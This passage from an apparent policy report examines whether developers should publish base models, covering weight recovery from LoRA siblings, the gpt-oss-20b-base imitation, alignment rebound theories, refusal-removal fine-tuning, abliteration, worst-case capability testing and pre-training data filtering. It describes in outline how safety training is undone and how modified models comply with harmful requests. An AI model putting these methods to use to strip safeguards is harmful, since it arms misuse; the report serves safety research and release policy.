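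The researchers tested the method on models whose base models were public, so they could compare the recovered weights with the originals. For Mistral 7B, a 2023 language model, they fine-tuned 15 siblings on random samples of the same chat data and used 12 of them for the recovery. The typical squared error per weight was about $10^{-16.5}$, compared with $10^{-8.7}$ for a single sibling. After a further stage of preference training, eight siblings were enough to reduce the error to about $10^{-22}$. The recovered models wrote text very similar to the originals'. Horwitz and colleagues say the recovery can take less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics processors. They did not test whether the recovered models complied with harmful requests, but with errors this small, the recovered models should behave like the base model.

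For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, the researchers used five LoRA versions that other people had shared online. They measured the perceptual distance between each model's pictures and the original model's. The average distance was 0.514 for the fine-tuned versions and 0.009 for the recovered model.

### When the method fails

The changes must have a low rank compared with the size of the matrix. In a test on an image classifier with a fixed number of siblings, the typical squared error was about $10^{-15.6}$ for rank-8 changes but $10^{-4.8}$ for rank-32 changes. The rank-32 result is hardly better than using one of the siblings from the main experiment, which had an error of $10^{-4.6}$. Horwitz and colleagues leave open the case where fine-tuning changes all the weights freely, and expect it to be the hardest.

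Major developers often train that way. The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured in published models, described in the section on weights, had nearly the highest possible rank. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no foundation model that had been both released in several versions and aligned with LoRA. They warned that both practices were becoming common and that a developer might combine them.

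They also argue that siblings are easy to find because people share many LoRA models online. But users can only fine-tune a model they have, so if the developer published just the safety-trained model, all the users' versions descend from it. Running the method on even a thousand of them would recover the safety-trained weights, which anyone can already download. The method could expose a hidden base model only if the developer published several low-rank descendants of it.

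Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defense once such a set of models is public, since nobody can take back the copies. A developer could avoid the problem by publishing only one fine-tuned model or by fine-tuning all the weights.

### Base-like behavior from gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, without a base version of either. Horwitz and colleagues' method requires models fine-tuned from the same base, and these two don't meet that requirement because they differ in size.

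Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, released a version of the smaller model that continues ordinary text. According to VentureBeat (2025), Morris had first tried and failed to get this behavior with prompts. He got the idea for another approach from a conversation with John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left the company. If the finished weights still contained most of what the model had learned in pre-training, a small low-rank update might restore the earlier behavior.

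Morris trained such an update on about 20,000 ordinary web documents and published the resulting model on Hugging Face as *gpt-oss-20b-base*. According to the model page, the update had 60,162,048 trained parameters out of about 21 billion, or 0.3%. In one sample on the page, the model responds to a question about the capital of France with more quiz questions instead of an answer, as a base model might.

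The new model also produced instructions that the original would refuse to give, such as how to build a weapon. In a short test, it reproduced passages from three of six books word for word. Morris's training on web documents was meant to change the model's style without teaching it anything new, so the model had probably memorized these passages beforehand.

Morris claimed to have "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error", not to have found OpenAI's original weights, VentureBeat reports. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that error without the real base model. The new model may partly imitate the web documents Morris chose, rather than the text OpenAI used. A researcher could test the method on a model with a public base version by measuring the KL divergence between the recovered base model and the real one. Morris planned to try the method on Qwen's models, some of which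 have public base versions.

The recovered model also retains some assistant behavior. It sometimes responds as a polite chatbot when a prompt looks like a conversation, and it can still work through reasoning tasks in the original chat format, though less well than before.

For this reason, some readers objected to the name. In a Hacker News thread started by polyrand, *GPT-OSS-20B extracted to a base model without alignment*, a commenter called fallpeak argued that the result is neither a base model nor unaligned. In this view, instruction training teaches a model how the assistant character behaves and makes it assume that every prompt is part of a conversation with that character. Morris's training seems to have weakened that assumption without removing the character.

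I think the objection is right about the name, and it also matters for misuse. Someone who wants answers to harmful questions would naturally phrase them as questions, which is the format most likely to make the model act like the assistant again and refuse. No one has published refusal rates or StrongREJECT scores for the model, so it's unclear how often this happens.

The training took four days on eight data-center GPUs, or 32 GPU-days. *Badllama 3* reported removing the refusals from the much larger Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes. The models and hardware differ, but for an attacker who only wants a model that doesn't refuse, imitating a base model seems to take much more computing time than removing the refusals directly.

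### Why a little training might reverse so much

Morris changed the model's behavior with far less training than OpenAI must have used to create it, possibly because later training is easier to undo than pre-training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this property elasticity and divide it into two parts. Resistance is the tendency of a pre-trained model to keep its original behavior, and rebound is the tendency of an aligned model to return to that behavior when someone trains it in the opposite direction to its alignment training.

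Their theory treats language models as compressors. A model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits, because a token it assigns probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token takes one bit at probability 1/2 and three bits at 1/8. Training a model on several datasets is therefore like compressing them all with a limited number of parameters. The total compressed length is shortest if the model mostly fits the largest dataset.

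Let $D_1$ be the large pre-training dataset, $D_2$ the smaller alignment dataset, and $D_3$ a still smaller dataset that someone adds later. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be normalized measures of how well the model compresses the first two. Ji and colleagues derive that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|},$$

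where $\Theta$ means "in proportion to, within constant factors". If there is 1,000 times as much pre-training data as alignment data, adding the new data changes the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast.

The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on them applies the same force to both, so if one is 1,000 times as stiff as the other, it stretches only a thousandth as far. Stiffness corresponds to the size of a dataset, and stretch to the change in the model's KL divergence from that dataset.

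The theorem is a weak basis for conclusions about real models. It describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but developers and attackers train in sequence. An attacker's fine-tuning also usually includes no pre-training data. The theorem further assumes that the probabilities of answers in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues list as the main limitation of their theory.

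The paper's signs are also inconsistent. It defines the normalized measure as a constant minus the compression rate, where a lower rate means shorter code. An increase in the measure should therefore mean better compression, but the paper interprets it as worse compression. The derivation may still support the claim that the fit to the smaller dataset changes much faster, but it doesn't establish that the fit gets worse.

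### Experiments on resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets, saving three snapshots during each run. They then trained earlier snapshots on answers generated by later ones, and later snapshots on answers generated by earlier ones. Training loss was lower for the later snapshots in all 27 comparisons.

The gap between backward and forward losses varied a lot. On safety data, the losses for neighboring snapshots were 0.2730 backward and 0.2809 forward in one test of Llama 2 7B, and 0.2008 and 0.2427 in one test of Llama 3 8B. The backward loss may be lower because the earlier snapshots wrote more predictable answers, so it isn't necessarily evidence that the model resists alignment. The first snapshot had already gone through some fine-tuning, so none of these runs returned a model to its base version.

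In the rebound test, Ji and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Copies trained on more safe answers started with better safety scores, but their scores fell faster before the decline slowed, and ended up worse. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive movie reviews and then negative ones.

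Rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models, across sizes of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training, across 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also showed rebound in the movie review test. If safety training works the same way in today's much larger models, their safeguards would be especially easy to undo, but the models tested are all from 2024 or earlier.

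Training on unsafe data teaches a model to be unsafe, whether or not it also moves the model back toward its pre-trained behavior. A safety score can't distinguish these two effects, because it doesn't measure how close the model's predictions are to the base model's.

### Measuring the distance from the base model

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did measure this, using harmless data, in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned finished models on 3,000 examples from a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions. One group of models got the examples with the largest gradients, which would change the weights most, another got examples with middling gradients, and a third got a random selection. The table shows each resulting model's KL divergence from the base model and from the original finished model, and how often attacks with harmful prompts succeeded.

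| Model and examples | Divergence from base | Divergence from finished | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

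Before this training, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against the Qwen model and 3.2% against the Llama model. The examples that weakened the safeguards most also left the predictions closest to the base model's, as expected from elasticity. But even when attacks on the Llama model succeeded almost five times as often, its predictions stayed much closer to the finished model's than to the base model's. So a model can lose a good part of its safeguards without its predictions returning most of the way to the base model's.

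The movement toward the base model may also have more to do with style than with safety. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients were mostly tasks with short answers, such as classification, which conflict with a chat model's tendency to give long ones. In parts of the final layer, these examples pushed the weights back toward the base model's somewhat more than examples with middling gradients did, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41. The middle layers showed no such effect.

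### A different explanation for rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without relying on the amount of pre-training data. In supervised fine-tuning, each update raises the scores of the tokens in the training example and lowers the score of every token in proportion to its current probability. Whatever the model is most likely to write therefore gets pushed down hardest. Under a simplifying assumption about how training on one token affects others, this gives a rebound force of

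$$F = -\pi^+ \sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^+)^2 + \pi^- \sum_j (\tilde\pi_j^-)^2.$$

Here $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities that the model gives a safe answer and an unsafe answer, and $\tilde\pi_i^+$ and $\tilde\pi_j^-$ are the probabilities of each next token within safe and unsafe answers. A negative force makes the model less safe.

Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time, and its unsafe answers begin with any of ten equally likely tokens. If every safe answer begins with the same token, the force is $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.89$. If the safe answers also begin with any of ten equally likely tokens, the force is $-0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.08$. On this account, the stock phrases that open most refusals would make safety training much easier to reverse.

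Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safety data, ranging from a fixed refusal template to answers in varied styles. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to follow instructions and then to answer safely, and then tried to reverse the safety training. At matched levels of safety, the models trained on narrower safety data lost that safety faster. This happened whether the last stage used harmful answers or harmless instructions.

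Rebound also occurred in the other direction. After the researchers trained models on data that made them broadly misaligned, a few updates on harmless answers removed most of the bad behavior. Ji and colleagues had found similar rebound in models trained first on negative movie reviews. Both a pull toward pre-training and the newer account could explain these results, so rapid reversal alone doesn't show that compression is the cause.

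A reversed model can differ from one that never had the training. In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues trained models in one direction, reversed the training until their scores roughly matched the starting level, and then repeated the original training. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behavior, so some trace of that stage had survived even though it wasn't visible in the scores. They argue that a simple pull toward the pre-training distribution doesn't explain these traces.

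Their theory covers supervised fine-tuning with limited data, and they could not measure the forces directly in models of this size. They present the experiments as consistent with the theory and say it's unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale.

### What withholding costs an attacker

The lack of a base model barely hinders an attacker who only wants to stop refusals, as the attacks on Qwen3 32B showed. Imitating a base model first would add work and leave the attacker with a worse assistant.

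Comparing outputs would be harder because it requires a second model without the safeguards. An imitation like Morris's might work, since emulated disalignment also worked when the researchers replaced the Llama 2 base model with Alpaca. Nobody appears to have tried this with gpt-oss. Subtracting weights would be pointless, because the difference between the finished model and the imitation is just the small update that the attacker trained.

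Withholding the base model most hinders an attacker who wants its exact weights. No published method appears to recover them from a single finished model if the developer fine-tuned all the weights. But if the developer released enough models fine-tuned from the same base with low-rank updates, an attacker might recover the base weights with only a few minutes of computing.

The exact weights matter mainly when unlearning has really removed something, because an imitation made from the finished model won't contain it either.

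## Whether to publish the base model

A developer cannot reverse the decision to publish a base model once people have downloaded the weights.

### What developers release

Developers differ on whether to publish base models. Meta, Google and Alibaba have published them for recent families, and many people build on them. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) includes a January 2026 census of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Three of the four models it names as having the most fine-tuned descendants were base models: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. The developers of OLMo, Apertus and Instella-MoE also release or announce checkpoints from intermediate stages. But OpenAI released only the finished gpt-oss models, and Qwen3 32B has no public base version. These examples don't show how common each practice is in late 2026.

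It is also unclear whether any developer has withheld a base model specifically for safety. Developers may have commercial or practical reasons for keeping one back, so a missing base model is not evidence of a safety motive. The nearest precedent is from 2023, when Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 because it had not had time to test the model's safety, though it held back the chat version as well as the base model. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how the company decided to release its Inkling models in 2026. It discusses testing, stages of access and data filtering at some length, but not base models.

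### The case for withholding

The simplest argument for withholding the base model is that it makes an attack harder. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make harmful fine-tuning laborious. By that standard, withholding the base model is worthwhile if it noticeably increases the work an attacker has to do. It doesn't when the finished model is an ordinary one, because the refusals are so easy to remove, but it would if the finished model resisted tampering well.

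Without the earlier model, an attacker also can't compare it with the finished one. Such comparisons seem to help little with removing refusals but a good deal with recovering deleted text. A developer who removes personal records or hazardous knowledge after pre-training therefore has a good reason not to publish the checkpoint from before the removal.

Some critics of open release make a broader argument. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* questions whether developers should release a model at all if it has dangerous latent capabilities and no robust guardrails. This objection applies to a dangerously capable base model, which has no trained guardrails, but it also applies to a finished model of the same capability if people can easily remove its refusals. It is therefore an objection to publishing capable weights of any kind, and it gives little reason to publish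 the finished model while holding back the base.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) takes a similar view of open weights in general. It notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and argues that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. A developer could apply this rule to each checkpoint separately, although the paper doesn't discuss base models as a special case.

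### The case for publishing

People who adapt models are the largest group to benefit, which is why Wang and colleagues favored publishing base models. The census found 234 fine-tuned versions of the Qwen3 1.7B base model alone. Finished models are popular starting points too. In a sample of derived models in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), 28 came from the finished version of Qwen2.5 1.5B and 15 from the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Many users could presumably start from a finished model, but someone who wants to train an assistant with different habits would first have to train away the existing ones.

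Safety researchers also need base models. Thinking Machines argues that researchers know how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights. One of its examples is the work of Qi and colleagues, who measured that shallowness by comparing finished models with their base models. They could not have done this for a model family whose base model was secret.

Auditors can use a base model as a reference. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) looks for signs in a model's internal activations that someone has altered its safety training. Its 14 test models include two Llama base models, finished models, and versions that other people had altered to remove refusals. Some methods for repairing damaged safeguards by adding back weight differences also need the model from before fine-tuning, which is sometimes the base model. People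 doing either task can often make a substitute from the finished model, so this argument for publishing the base model is weaker than the one about research.

A developer can share a base model with a vetted group instead of publishing it or keeping it private. Thinking Machines suggests giving vetted safety researchers access to a model's weights before any public release, and Casper and colleagues list staged deployment among the main tools for managing open weights. Doing the same with a base model would let researchers and auditors use it. People outside the group could not adapt it, and it would be somewhat more likely to leak than if the developer kept it private.

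### Testing as if the safeguards were gone

A developer can also assume that people will remove a model's refusals, and test how much harm the model could do without them. Wallace and colleagues did this for OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss in 2025, focusing on the 120-billion-parameter model.

The researchers started from a nearly finished checkpoint and trained it further in two ways. The first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell close to 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The second aimed to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and solve biology tasks. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competition challenges.

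The released model's refusals had concealed much of what it could do. It scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it declined to answer, while the retrained model scored higher than human experts. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this.

Wallace and colleagues then compared the retrained model with existing models. OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability, did better on every internal biology test except one, where the retrained gpt-oss led by one point. On four tests run with SecureBio, which works on biological risks, the retrained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. The researchers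 concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not advance them substantially.

The researchers had not retrained the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models. If anything, this strengthens the conclusion about gpt-oss. The test is also relevant to the base model, which OpenAI didn't publish. The researchers assumed an attacker who could not train such a model from scratch. That attacker would rather start from the checkpoint that had already been through OpenAI's extensive reasoning training than from the base model, which had not.

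Thinking Machines ran a similar study for Inkling and Inkling-Small, fine-tuning versions of both to comply with harmful requests and testing them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity tasks. It reports that these helpful-only versions gave no assistance beyond that of existing open-weight models. Four outside organizations also tested the models, covering general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and loss of control. They found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase the risk beyond that of existing open models.

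This is less of a worst case than OpenAI's test, because Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply but not training them to become better at dangerous tasks. It also gives no scores. However, it rightly concludes that developers of open weights should not count refusals as a lasting safeguard.

Both companies asked whether their model would add to what people could already download. That is a sensible question about a single release, but the answer depends on what others have released. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues object that this standard changes over time and that OpenAI applied it under its own internal framework without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

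The standard for comparison has risen considerably since gpt-oss was released. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes tests that Anthropic published in September 2026 on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. A developer who compares a new model with GLM-5.3 can release something far more capable than gpt-oss and still truthfully report that it adds little to what is already available.

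The UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case testing after adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases. If a developer publishes both the base model and a finished model from which unlearning has removed hazardous knowledge, an attacker would get more of that knowledge from the base model, so the developer needs to test both.

### Leaving hazardous material out of pre-training

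Whether to publish the base model would matter less if the model had never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about biological threats. None of the models went through formal instruction tuning, so the results apply quite directly to published base models.

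The filter worked in two stages. A keyword search first let through every document with fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious terms, about 92% of the pre-training documents. A small language model trained to classify documents could then select which of the rest to remove. This classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model. In the strongest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the pre-training documents and 9.36% of those in the final training stage.

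The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about hazardous biology, but about as well on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Models protected by later training had withstood less than a tenth as much. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the text in the filtered models' original training, but an attacker would still have to find that much text on the right subjects.

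Filtering may be less effective in practice. The researchers took their keywords from documents that accompany the same benchmark they used to measure hazardous knowledge, so the filter may have suited the test unusually well. The models were also small, and the researchers stopped training when the unfiltered one answered about half of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need more extensive filtering. Thinking Machines says a model with strong general reasoning might be able to work out some of what the filter removed.

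Filtering also didn't stop models from using the missing facts when the researchers supplied them in the prompt, as a search tool might. Adding a safeguard after pre-training helped, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts.

Other tests have had mixed results. The UK AI Security Institute reports that Anthropic also found that filtering reduced harmful capabilities while preserving useful ones. OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. It filtered the model's pre-training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the data it used from several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biological data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After training both to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology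 than expected from its general ability.

This is weak evidence against thorough filtering, because a model that sees half as many documents on a subject can still learn it. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the filter matter a lot, and complain that developers rarely publish how much data they removed. They conclude from the studies so far that filtering can build durable safeguards when it covers an entire field of science or engineering. It has not done so for narrower scientific topics, or for general tendencies such as toxicity and willingness to answer harmful requests. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

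Filtering the training data makes a base model safer to publish mainly where the danger comes from specialized knowledge, as in parts of biology. It does little to prevent fraud or harassment, which don't require such knowledge.

### Modified models already in circulation

Many attackers don't need to remove safeguards themselves. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face prohibits models designed for cyberattacks. In October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for that purpose, but left other modified versions of the model up.

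These counts include many copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched more widely and found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 held original modified models. Another 8,164 held compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers, and the rest were mostly blends of several models. Monthly originals rose from about 89 to about 338 after a free program reduced the work to a single command. An automated classifier sorted the repositories, and 10a Labs did not check its accuracy against human judgments.

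Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 modified models on 50 unsafe requests. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

There seems to be no count of how many of these models were made from base models and how many from finished ones. The "base_model" tag on Hugging Face doesn't separate the two because, as *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains, it records whichever model the new one was made from. A version of a finished assistant therefore lists that assistant as its "base model".

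Most of the indirect evidence suggests that people who want a model without safeguards start from a finished model rather than a base model. One common method, abliteration, removes a model's refusal direction, so it only makes sense for a model that already refuses. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that by May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, and that they outnumbered models whose safeguards people had removed in other ways.

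Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it works on both kinds of model. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models and tested a random sample of 12 for each method of making them, along with the models they came from. The table shows the share of 55 harmful requests that each group answered without using a known refusal phrase.

| How people made the uncensored model | Source models | Uncensored models |
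|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Abliteration | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging several models | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

The source models for fine-tuning refused nearly 80% of the requests. A base model would rarely refuse, and this measure counts even rambling as an answer, so most of the source models in this small sample were probably finished models. In the last two rows, the source models were often already uncensored.

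Some people do start from base models. Lin and colleagues describe an uncensored assistant made by fine-tuning the base version of Mistral 7B on conversations with the refusals removed. They also count untouched base models as uncensored, including the Mistral 7B base model, which people had downloaded almost 20 million times. The download count doesn't measure misuse, since most users presumably want the model for ordinary work. GPT-J-6B, an older base model with no safety training to undo, reportedly powered chatbots that criminals sold on underground forums.

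Withholding future base models would affect only part of this supply. It would not prevent abliteration, and people who now fine-tune base models could switch to finished models. Withdrawing a base model after release would achieve even less. 10a Labs found that each original uncensored model had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, often on other accounts and websites, so a model usually survives when one account disappears.

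### Theft of internal versions

A developer that publishes no base models may still keep models without safeguards. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 for comparison, and Anthropic has described a helpful-only version of one of its own closed models. Someone could steal such a version regardless of what the developer publishes, so protecting it is a matter of computer security rather than release policy.

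How much the theft of an unmitigated model would matter depends on whether the finished model's weights are public. If they are, a thief gains little from a version that only lacks refusals, because anyone can easily make one. If the weights are closed, the main loss is the weights themselves. A thief who took the finished version could fine-tune away its refusals, as with any open model. Stealing the unmitigated version would save only that step, unless the developer had also removed knowledge from the finished one.

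The versions made for worst-case testing could be more valuable. They do not refuse requests, and they have extra training in dangerous subjects, which an outsider might need specialist data and a large computing budget to reproduce. For gpt-oss, the extra capability was modest compared with o3, but the same test on a stronger model could produce a version much more dangerous than either the base model or the finished one. A developer can limit this risk by making few copies of the test version, restricting access to its weights and deleting it after the tests.
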